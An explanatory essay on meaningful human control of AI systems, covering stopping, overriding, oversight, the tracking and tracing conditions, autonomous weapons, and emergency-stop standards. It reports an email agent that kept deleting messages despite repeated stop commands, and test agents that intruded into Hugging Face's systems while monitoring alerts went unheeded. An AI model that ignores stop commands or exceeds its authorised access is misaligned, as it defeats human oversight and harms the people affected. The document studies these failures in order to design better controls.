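# Meaningful human control over AI systems: stopping them, overriding them, and keeping them from covertly steering people

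## What human control of an AI system means

Human control of an AI system means that people can understand what the system does, stop it, and take over its task or overrule its output. It also requires that the system has not shaped their judgement without their knowledge. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers study it, mostly under the names "human oversight" and "meaningful human control". "Meaningful human control" is control good enough that the system's behaviour responds to human reasons and a person can fairly be held responsible for it.

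Control can fail because the system does not follow instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, let an AI assistant called OpenClaw work on her email. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported the incident, and the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced her messages on his weblog. She had told the program to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the program condenses its record of a long conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. The program began deleting emails. From her phone she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it continued until she ran to the computer that hosted it and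 killed every process there, according to her message in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The evidence is Yue's own posts and screenshots. Her explanation covers the lost instruction, but not why the three later commands had no effect.

Control can also fail when the system follows its instructions exactly. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users of X to one of two feeds for seven weeks. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed reorders those posts and adds others from accounts the user does not follow (University of St. Gallen, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*). Among people who had been on the chronological feed, those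 switched to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to put inflation, immigration and crime high among their political priorities, and more likely to follow conservative accounts. Switching people the other way produced no comparable change, partly because they kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm.

Such a user can leave the algorithmic feed with a click, but leaving does not restore her earlier priorities, and as far as she can tell, she chose the accounts she now follows. The shifts are averages of a few points, so nobody can say which individuals changed, and the researchers found no effect on party allegiance. Still, X's feed would pass a test of control that checked only whether the buttons work, even though the feed has affected the user's judgement about when to press them.

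### Agents, recommenders and decision systems

OpenClaw is an AI agent, which is software that pursues a task over many steps, choosing each action and carrying it out with tools such as an email account or a command line. Older assistants mostly waited for a request. The Krebs article *How AI Assistants Are Moving the Security Goalposts* describes how OpenClaw's makers designed it to take the initiative based on what it has stored about the user's life.

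A recommender system, such as X's algorithmic feed, is software that chooses or ranks what each person sees, usually by predicting how that person will respond. A decision system scores people, sets their options, or advises the official who decides about them. Decision systems produce credit scores, ranked lists of job applicants, and the estimate of reoffending risk that a judge reads before sentencing.

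Developers do not write most of this behaviour by hand. They train it. The software produces an output, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the software's internal parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. After very many rounds the parameters, written θ, approach those that give the largest expected total:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

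Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. When developers train a feed on engagement, $r_t$ counts clicks, viewing time, replies and similar behaviour. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever a user watches a video to the end, and one user finishes 40% of documentaries but 70% of short clips. Showing her clips then earns more reward, even if she would say she wants to watch more documentaries. The formula doesn't include her considered view or require her tastes to be the same at step $T$ as at step 1. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a similar example in which a recommender that its developers optimise for immediate enjoyment may show more and more short, fast, high-stimulation content, and so change what people are inclined to want later.

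The data for the next round of training come from the same users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop. If the software estimates that a user has little interest in a category, it seldom shows it, so the user has few chances to respond and the estimate goes uncorrected. A temporary campaign that pushes the category into the feed can therefore change the feed even after the campaign ends, because users' responses update the software's estimates. The new feed may be closer to what the user liked all along, so a change in the feed doesn't prove that the user's tastes have changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who push back by deliberately ignoring some recommendations to protect their existing tastes, but it doesn't measure how many people do this.

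### Stop, pause, takeover, override, oversight

Several different acts go by the name of control, and a person may have one of them available and lack the others.

A stop is a human command that ends or suspends a system's activity, such as pressing the red button beside an escalator. A pause is a stop that lets the system resume its work later, as when someone halts a robot vacuum cleaner to let the dog past and then restarts it from the same spot. How well either works depends on whether it leaves the system in a safe state, in which the system and whatever it was acting on do no further harm. A stopped escalator is usually in a safe state, but a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not.

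In a takeover, a person assumes manual control of the task, as a driver does when she brakes to disengage cruise control and manages the speed herself. This requires more of the person than stopping the system would, because she must be able to do the task and must know what is happening when she takes over.

An override replaces one output and leaves the system running. A driver who turns left when the navigation screen shows right has overridden it, and the navigation keeps computing routes. That is harmless in a car, but when a bank clerk overrides a bad credit score, the same model still scores the next applicant. The European Union's AI Act treats overriding and stopping as separate powers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and also to interrupt the system so that it halts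 in a safe state.

These acts are part of an ongoing job called oversight. A supermarket employee oversees a row of self-checkout tills, for example, by watching them and stepping in when one misreads a bag of onions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and that requires one or more people to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody must assign the job, train the person and give them time for it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues count flagging a case, passing it up to a superior and having the system retrained as forms of intervention. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists taking over manually, overwriting outputs and stopping operations as distinct actions an overseer may take, and adds that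 the overseer may call in others, such as developers who can adapt the system.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the literature classifies people by their position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think this spatial picture has caused much confusion and replace it with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce any output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default, but they can intervene to prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

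These arrangements are only one step apart on an older ten-step scale of automation, but they differ greatly when the human doesn't respond. At level five, the computer acts only if the human approves. At level six, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the human has fallen asleep, a level-six system will go ahead with every action, while a level-five system will do nothing.

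Humans are out of the loop when nobody can affect an output before it takes effect. In an example from Baum and Laux, a single car can put its driver in all these positions. If the car asks for confirmation before each lane change, the driver is in the loop for lane changes. If it reroutes around traffic unless she objects, she is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to correct, but she may be able to set its sensitivity in advance and revise the setting after seeing how it behaves. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control. They distinguish it from periodic review of logs, which can change future decisions but not those already logged.

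None of these positions guarantees control. In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 asked diplomats to imagine a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information. She is fully in the loop by the causal test, because the weapon doesn't fire unless she presses the button. But she would fire on a school bus as readily as on a tank, because the light looks the same for both.

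The civilian equivalent is an official who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judging any of them. Baum and Laux argue that such a person is not an overseer, and that someone outside the process with the training and authority to intervene may give better protection. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

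Human control may not require anyone to be in the loop. Article 36's own paper discusses munitions that search a target area and strike the first object whose heat signature matches a stored pattern. The commander chooses the area and the moment, but not the vehicle that is hit. If the area is small and the time short, the commander can be expected to know what else might be hit and to call off the attack if necessary. This is a real form of control, though it weakens as the area and duration increase.

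What a person can bring to a position is a better guide than the position itself. Drawing on earlier work, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (knowing what one needs to know about the system and its situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Yue knew what was happening and meant to stop it, but she lacked the causal power to do so from her phone. The X user has ample causal power, since she can switch tabs, but she has a weaker grasp of what the feed is doing to her. Her self-control, which *Secure human oversight of AI* explains as keeping agency over one's own actions, is also less secure.

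AI systems can also shape the judgment of the professionals who oversee them. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and can change its priorities and alarm thresholds. After long use, the system's predictions have shaped her sense of which patients are in danger, and they still influence her when she overrides an alert. The case is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Such influence matters because an overseer is a useful check only to the extent that she could have reached a different view on her own.

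### Where the phrase comes from

The term "meaningful human control" began as a reply to a British defence minister, who told the House of Lords in March 2013 that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The following month, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that this promise ruled out little, because someone always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. The Ministry of Defence's own 2011 doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* control over each attack. At a minimum, the operator should have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects; a positive human action should start the attack; and the people responsible should be accountable for the outcome.

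*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with coining the term "meaningful human control" and records that many states welcomed it at expert talks that May. The term appealed partly because diplomats could discuss control without first agreeing on what "autonomy" means. But it was vague. UNIDIR found people using it for control over weapon systems, over certain critical functions and over individual attacks, which are quite different demands. It also cited the analyst Paul Scharre, who had noted that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed minimum standard. UNIDIR answered that the law of war already uses undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016)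 says the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept needs further definition. It suggests some elements, including predictable technology, accurate information for the user and the potential for timely intervention.

The phrase then spread well beyond weapons. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) applies it to vehicles, medicine and care, and recommender and decision-support systems. The driver of a partly automated car may have too little time to react when the automation reaches its limits. A diagnostic tool may amplify existing biases, and recruitment software may steer the people who are supposed to decide whom to hire. In all these systems, speed, opacity and the number of people involved make it hard to say afterwards who was in charge.

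A responsibility gap exists when nobody can fairly bear responsibility for a harm that a system caused. Suppose the partly automated car hands back control a second before a crash, and someone is injured. The driver could not have reacted, the engineers could not have foreseen that exact situation, and the regulator had approved the design, so each has a decent excuse. Abbink and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot be drunk and that relaxing human control need not open a gap, so they do not conclude that more control is always better. Adding a person does not necessarily close a gap either. The operator who presses whenever the light comes on can be blamed, but she never had a real choice to answer for. A leading philosophical theory of meaningful human control, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, instead sets two conditions, called tracking and tracing. Tracking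 requires that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons or facts changed. Tracing requires that an outcome can be followed back to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it.

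## What makes human control meaningful

### Guidance control

Tracking and tracing come from the philosophy of free will, which asks when people control their own actions well enough to answer for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for what they do even if everything they do has causes. A compatibilist can judge responsibility by the kind of process that produced an action, and that process may include a machine. If responsibility depended on a special human power to act free of causes, nobody could hand a decision to a machine and remain responsible for it.

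Fischer and Ravizza call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". The process that leads to a person's action must respond to reasons, which means that in a wide enough range of situations, a person acting through that process would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. A man whose agoraphobia keeps him from going out to help someone in the street lacks guidance control, because he recognises the reason to go but can't act on it. Judging whether someone has guidance control involves asking what they would do in situations that may never arise, much as people call a glass fragile without dropping it.

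The process must also be the person's own. She makes it her own when she sees, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to her because of them. Someone who decides something important by tossing a coin knows that she is relying on chance, so she can't blame the coin. If someone is manipulated, the process isn't her own even when it responds to reasons, because the reasons are somebody else's.

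The coin is a simple tool that a person uses to make a decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon or a car the same way, as part of the process through which people act, and ask whether the people and the machine together meet Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements.

### Tracking

To say what it means for a process containing software to respond to reasons, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan sees Roger Federer serving for the Wimbledon title against Rafael Nadal, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. In fact rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing the end of the previous year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The fan's belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she didn't know it, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Nozick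 therefore says that a person knows something only if two conditionals hold in addition to her having a true belief:

- If it were not so, she would not believe it.
- If it were so, she would believe it.

A device, like a believer, can track a fact. Suppose a weapon's sensor reports whether children are near a target. It tracks their presence if it would report them when they are there and would not report them when they aren't. A sensor stuck on "no children" doesn't track their presence, even though it gives the right answer at every site without children.

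The tracking condition requires a system to respond to facts and, in the same way, to the moral reasons of the relevant people. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but not when only the humidity varies.

The standard test case is a classifier trained on labelled photographs to tell wolves from huskies. It does very well on new photographs of the same kind. But most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs did not, so the classifier learned to detect snow.

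| Photograph | Classifier's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Yes |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Yes |
| Husky in snow | Wolf | No |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | No |

The classifier passes an ordinary accuracy test, which draws mostly on the top two rows, but it fails at tracking, which concerns all four. Suppose a sheep farmer connects it to a device that drives wolves away. His reason for using it is to protect the sheep from wolves, but the device responds to the weather. Although he can switch it on and off as he likes, it still doesn't do what he has reason to want.

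Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept two consequences of this condition that may seem odd. One is that a system can be under meaningful human control without tracking its operator's reasons. Their definition requires only that it track the reasons of some relevant human, who may be a designer, a legislator or a policy-maker. They think an automated car should obey the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not an individual driver's peculiar interpretation of them. So a car that refuses to speed for a late driver can be under meaningful human control, even though the driver might say it is out of her control.

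They also accept that a system under human control may be used for bad ends. A commander might know that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and still use it for an unlawful attack because of the military advantage. The weapon responds to the features she wants it to, and she understands it well. On their account both conditions hold, and she is plainly guilty. This seems right to me about blame, since a theory that excused her because she had picked a crude weapon would be useless.

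### Tracing

The usual example of tracing is a drunk driver who causes a crash. When he crashes, he is too drunk to respond to reasons, so he has no guidance control. People blame him anyway, because while sober he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive and that this was dangerous. His responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged him or tampered with his brakes, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

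In this example, one man's earlier choice explains his later state. With machines, responsibility can trace back through many people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the system steers by default, although the pilot can override it. Before he flies, he should check, or have someone else check, that the cockpit will allow him to do what he may have to do. If he neglects this and then cannot avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missing check. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if he did his part, responsibility may trace back to one of them. Designers therefore also have a duty to build systems that users can inspect.

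The trail must end with someone who can understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may fairly hold them to account for it. The same person must meet both requirements, knowing the system and recognizing their own responsibility. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Nobody is malicious and the information exists, but there is a responsibility gap because no one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

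An organisation can't close a responsibility gap just by naming a general as the person responsible. Before launching an autonomous weapon, the general would have to judge whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether its operators had enough training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently make all these judgments. They also cite the worry that people who rely on computers for decisions come to feel less responsible for the results.

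### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons the system should follow, and one situation usually involves many people's reasons or several of one person's. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio responded by placing reasons on a scale from near to distant. A driver who wants her car to steer right may intend to leave the motorway, which is a near reason. Her plans to get home and go to bed early are more distant, as is her aim of doing well at work. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes how the scale extends beyond the driver to the values and norms of society. Designers can use the scale to list the reasons a car might follow, but not to decide whether a distant reason should prevail over a nearer one.

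Veluwenkamp (2022) thinks this discussion conflates two kinds of reasons. A motivating reason is what actually moves someone to act, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason. Researchers who apply the tracking condition to cars and smart homes mostly write about intentions and plans, which belong with motivating reasons.

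Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theory of guidance control does. A drug addict acts on her desire for a high and her belief that the drug will provide one, but she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop. If acting on one's motives were enough for control, both she and someone under hypnosis would have it.

This makes it difficult to assign responsibility. Some supporters of the account use tracking to identify who is responsible. If a car follows the driver's intentions, for example, they hold the driver responsible for what it does. But on some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, reasons don't belong to anyone in particular. If braking would prevent suffering, that is equally a reason for the driver, the designer and the regulator, so the car's response to it doesn't show which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp sees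 three ways forward. Supporters could deny that such shared reasons exist, but they would then have to reject a popular family of moral theories. They could go back to motives, but they would lose the support of the theories of responsibility that made tracking attractive. Or they could use tracing alone to assign responsibility, which he finds most plausible.

I think his proposal is the best repair, but it has a problem he doesn't discuss. The unlawful commander's weapon responds to her motives but not to the strong normative reasons against the attack. On his reading, the weapon therefore seems to fail the tracking condition, and the attack falls outside meaningful human control, although tracing still makes her responsible. So it is hard to accept his reading and still claim that a fully controlled system can pursue bad ends. The proposal also has a practical problem, because a designer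 who builds a car to follow normative reasons has to decide what those are, and the owner may disagree.

### Four design properties and a hiring tool

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned tracking and tracing into four properties that developers can work on. One of their examples is a hypothetical hiring tool. Job candidates record video answers to set questions, and the software correlates their facial expressions, words and tone of voice with traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. Its developers trained it on current employees' video interviews and performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the candidates who meet it. Candidates never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer get an explanation of them. The employer wants to save money and increase diversity, and believes that software is less likely to discriminate than people.

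Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues don't mark this tool property by property, but their description is detailed enough to do so.

The first proposed requirement is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Makers of automated cars already specify the roads and weather that a car can handle. The moral version adds what the system ought to do. A hammer, for example, can injure someone but ought only to drive nails. For a hiring tool, the domain would cover the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the candidates' interest in deciding how they present themselves. The tool fails this requirement because its employer hopes for diversity but has set no limits. It would meet the requirement better if the employer had specified which jobs the tool may score and which signals it may use, with candidates' interests represented in those decisions, and the developers had built it to stay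 within those limits.

People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. In hiring, the important representation is that of competence, which the software bases on whatever traits correlated with good reviews among existing staff. If past managers liked confident talkers, the software will treat a confident voice as a sign of competence, just as the image classifier treated snow as a sign of a wolf. Without explanations, the employer can't notice this. To meet the requirement, the tool would need a description of competence for the particular job that employer, candidates and developers can all recognise, and it would have to explain its scores in those terms.

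The next property concerns power. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems:

$$\text{responsibility} \;\le\; \text{authority} \;\le\; \text{ability}$$

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to decide, and have authority only over what they are able to handle. The employer has ample authority, since she sets the pass mark and decides whom to hire, but her ability is poor because she can't assess a score that comes without reasons. A manager who merely signs off the list, through automation bias or lack of time, has the final say in name only. The employer would need reasons for the scores, time to look at rejected candidates and the power to reinstate them. Candidates' ability matters too, because without feedback they can't tell how to represent themselves.

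Finally, the software's actions must be linked to human decisions in both directions. Whoever makes a morally important decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and it should be possible to trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it. The hiring tool partly meets this condition, because a candidate's rejection can be traced to a pass mark that the employer chose. But it can't be traced further if nobody recorded who decided to train the software on performance reviews or to score faces. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that designers log such decisions, and they acknowledge that this is probably stricter than the original tracing condition.

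They regard each property as necessary and as a matter of degree. A system that completely lacks one of them is not under meaningful human control, but having all of them may not be enough. They leave open how much of each is needed, which depends on the context. An auditor could therefore use the list to reject this hiring tool, but would need more than the list to certify an improved version.

### What the controller is for

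In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the person who controls a weapon has to fill three roles. She is a fail-safe who prevents breaches of the laws of war. She makes accountability possible, because there is someone to answer for the attack. She is also a moral agent, so that a person and not a machine makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property.

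Amoroso and Tamburrini don't think one formula can secure all this for every weapon. They adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the top level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, a program needs a person's approval for each attack, and at the fourth, it attacks unless a supervisor vetoes it. At the bottom level, a program selects and attacks targets based on goals that people set at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the top two levels the default and never allow the bottom one. States could agree on exceptions to the default as if-then rules that take account of the mission, the place and how the weapon works. Approval of each attack may be enough if commanders have mapped the targets in advance, and a veto may be enough if the weapon defends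 an occupied site against incoming rockets. Learned decision-making, loitering and swarming all count in favour of more human control because they make a weapon less predictable.

The three roles help answer a common complaint about meaningful human control, that people demand it without saying what it is for. The purpose might be safety, accountability, human dignity, the consent of the people affected, or public trust in an institution. Where people need control, and which people need it, depends on the purpose. For safety, people belong wherever the evidence shows they reduce errors, and in some systems they may only add errors. For dignity, a human may have to take the last step before a lethal act even if the machine is more accurate. In parole decisions, the prisoner may need some control, through the ability to challenge a risk score. If public trust were the only goal, the appearance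 of control might be enough.

This complaint succeeds against the slogan alone. It is weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who say they aim to prevent unreasonable risks and keep humans responsible, and against Amoroso and Tamburrini, who list their purposes. Still, the purposes can conflict, and Amoroso and Tamburrini don't rank their three roles. For example, an operator whose presence protects the dignity of those under attack might make more mistakes than the software would.

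Each word in "meaningful human control" is also ambiguous. "Meaningful" can describe the human, as when only a trained radiologist should supervise software that reads X-rays. It can also describe the control, or the things that matter in life, such as deciding what counts as good art or a good job candidate. The "human" may be a designer, an operator, a government or the person the system judges. "Control" may extend to the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the decision to use the system at all. One reading of the tracking condition even allows a machine to be the controller, because software that weighed moral reasons as a human does would satisfy the condition with no person involved in any particular decision.

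Tracing rules out that last reading, because it requires a person who understands the system and answers for it. Most of the other readings are compatible and identify different places where control can fail, and the hiring tool failed in several of them. But the ambiguity exposes an omission, because tracing covers only the people who design, deploy or use a system. It leaves out others the system affects, such as a rejected job candidate or a cyclist who can't tell whether a driverless car has detected her. Tracking can require the system to respond to their reasons, but it gives them no way to insist on this.

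### Control set in advance

Wood (2026) instead objects that tracking demands too much. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72°F when a colleague is coming whose medical condition means he may fall ill in a cold room. That is a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat can't register it. A smart thermostat that adjusts to how warm its owner feels might even cool the room because he is wearing a thick sweater. In Wood's view, the owner still controls the thermostat, and if the colleague gets ill, the owner is at fault for forgetting about him. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, though with gross negligence.

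Wood uses this to defend some weapons that leave humans out of the loop after launch. Users control these weapons beforehand by limiting their range, payload, sensors, operating time, area and targets. For example, an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration can distinguish tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. Soldiers likewise have to think before throwing a grenade, because it can't tell people apart. Wood calls a weapon used in this way an extension of its user's will. He adds that requiring direct control over every individual attack would be a "ban in disguise" and would outlaw anti-missile defences that armed forces already use.

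His argument rests on the stated assumptions that the users act in good faith and that the system does not keep learning after launch.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept much of this. They assess the whole process, including people, interfaces and surroundings, so they don't require the machine to understand moral reasons by itself. They say that an automated car that can't safely interact with cyclists may still be under control if it has a separate lane. By the same reasoning, an anti-tank weapon can track the reason to spare farmers if its users would have sent it elsewhere had farmers been around. The thermostat and its owner together track the colleague's health as long as the owner would turn up the heat. Both sides blame the owner who forgot, and they differ mainly over whether to call his negligence a form of control.

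The disagreement is more substantial when circumstances change after launch. If a farmer does go out on his tractor that night, neither the weapon nor any person will respond. Wood compares this to the risk of firing long-range artillery and wants to reduce it with tighter limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini put full autonomy after launch on their bottom level, which is outside meaningful human control. Their later work, which Calvert summarises, comes closer to Wood's position by describing a policy of "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the system to an operational box. Wood's case is convincing for a short mission over ground that is almost certainly empty, but it weakens as the time and area grow, as with the target-searching munitions that Article 36 discussed.

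Limits set in advance are also useful outside war. Summer Yue's email assistant lost her instruction to wait for her approval, but it could not have deleted any emails if it had not had permission to delete them.

### Measuring control and verifying tracking

Calvert reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare and found that attempts to put the idea into practice were diverging. One framework for weapons concentrates on the operator and leaves out other people who influence the system. For automated driving, he and his colleagues developed a method that scores how far each person involved with a vehicle can exert meaningful control. He now proposes a framework for any field, which divides a system into its components and relates them to people at different distances from the machine. Scores like those for driving could help a manufacturer compare two designs. But because they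 measure tracing, they can miss other faults. A car may have well-trained, responsible people behind it and still have learned to detect the wrong thing.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to human reasons, a condition they call tracking. An engineer can check a thermostat by inspecting its mechanism, but most of the evidence about a learned system has to come from testing it. That evidence may be incomplete, because tracking also depends on what the system would do in situations it has never encountered.

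Some of these situations are easy to create. A tester who suspects that the wolf classifier relies on snow can show it huskies in snow, and a single wrong answer may be enough to expose the problem. It is harder to show that there is no problem. If the classifier errs on a proportion $p$ of such photographs, the chance that it gets $n$ of them right in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

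$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So after 3,000 correct answers, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. But this applies only to huskies in snow, not to huskies in fog, and only if the test photographs are a fair sample of those the classifier will be given. Yue's assistant also passed its test on a small inbox and then failed on a large one.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such systems are probabilistic and suggest setting a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. Verification is then possible, but only for specified situations and a specified error rate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues are more doubtful about moral limits. They mention methods that give probabilistic guarantees about outcomes, but warn that these may not hold in real applications, because morally relevant matters are hard to quantify and people disagree about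 them. A tester can compare an image classifier's answer for a photograph of a husky with the correct label, but a hiring tool is harder to check. She can test whether changing a candidate's tone of voice alters the score, which may show that the tool responds to something irrelevant. To show that it tracks competence, she would also need to know how well the rejected candidates would have done the job, which the employer never finds out.

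Systems that learn during use are even harder to verify, because test results apply only to the version tested. Wood excludes such systems from his defence for this kind of reason. Calvert, by contrast, assumes that an automated vehicle that uses AI will get better at following human reasons as it learns. It might instead learn to rely on something like the snow, and its makers would have to repeat their tests to find out.

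## How a running AI system is stopped

Tests can miss faults that appear only in use, so people also need a way to stop a system while it is running. An international standard has covered emergency stops on industrial machinery since the 1990s, and much of it also applies to software.

### The stop button on a machine

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the second edition of ISO 13850, defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to reduce danger to people, the machine or the work in progress. It must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, but it must not disable equipment for freeing trapped people. After a stop, no start command may take effect until someone resets the function by hand. A later edition, ISO (2015), still exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. According to the manufacturer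 Leuze, the button must be red on a yellow background so that people recognise it without thinking.

People shouldn't have to think about the consequences of pressing an emergency stop button. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller has no time to work out whether the button might make things worse. ISO therefore requires designers to assess the risks beforehand and decide how fast the machine should slow down and in what order its parts should shut off.

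A second standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines the methods of stopping, called "stop categories." Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* warns that people often confuse these categories with the emergency stop. The emergency stop is a safety function, while a stop category describes how the machine comes to rest.

| Stop category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards |
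|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | Off |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The machine stops under control | On |

Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop. It cuts the power fastest, but it isn't always the safest choice. *Stop Categories*, a blog post on machine safety, notes that a vertical arm may drop its load when it loses power. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which magnetically grips a piece of metal while a machine works on it. If the chuck loses power while the metal is spinning, the metal can fly off, so the chuck may have to stay on after everything else has stopped. Category 2 suits equipment that needs power to stay safe, but the standards do not allow it for emergency stops, because a machine with live power can still hurt someone.

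Stopping a software agent abruptly can leave a task half done. Suppose a company uses an agent to move its customers to a new billing system. For each customer, the agent closes the old account, opens a new one and sends an email. If an engineer kills the program after it closes the old account but before it opens the new one, that customer has no account. A controlled stop would let the agent finish with the current customer before the program ends. A pause would keep the program loaded and its access intact, but it would also leave any fault in place.

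The best way to stop an agent depends on whether its next action or a half-finished one would do more harm. If it has misspelled some names, it can finish updating the current customer's account before stopping. If it is paying refunds to strangers, the engineer should kill it at once and repair any half-updated account later. Programmers can make this choice easier by grouping changes into a "transaction", which takes effect completely or not at all. An immediate stop partway through would then leave the account unchanged. But emails can't be unsent this way, so software with effects outside its database may still have no safe state it can reach instantly.

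### From noticing to repair

Stopping the billing agent takes more than a command. Suppose it starts charging customers ten times what they owe.

Before people can stop a misbehaving AI system, someone has to notice the problem. Without monitoring, the first sign may be a complaint. Monitoring software can detect the problem much sooner, but its alerts are useful only if someone recognises their importance. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody gave them high enough priority for staff to connect them in time.

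Someone then has to decide whether the alarm is real and whether it justifies a stop. The person on duty may lack the authority to halt billing for the whole company, or may spend an hour looking for someone who has it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, who thinks a kill switch is hopeless unless a company has settled its policies in advance. Mark Nitzberg, director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, adds that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

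A stop command has to reach the program by a reliable route. Summer Yue typed her stop commands into a chat, where the assistant had to interpret them like any other message. An emergency stop on a machine overrides its other functions. The closest equivalent in software is a command to the operating system, which ends the program regardless of how the program interprets it. An operator who may be away from the computer needs a way to send that command remotely without going through the agent.

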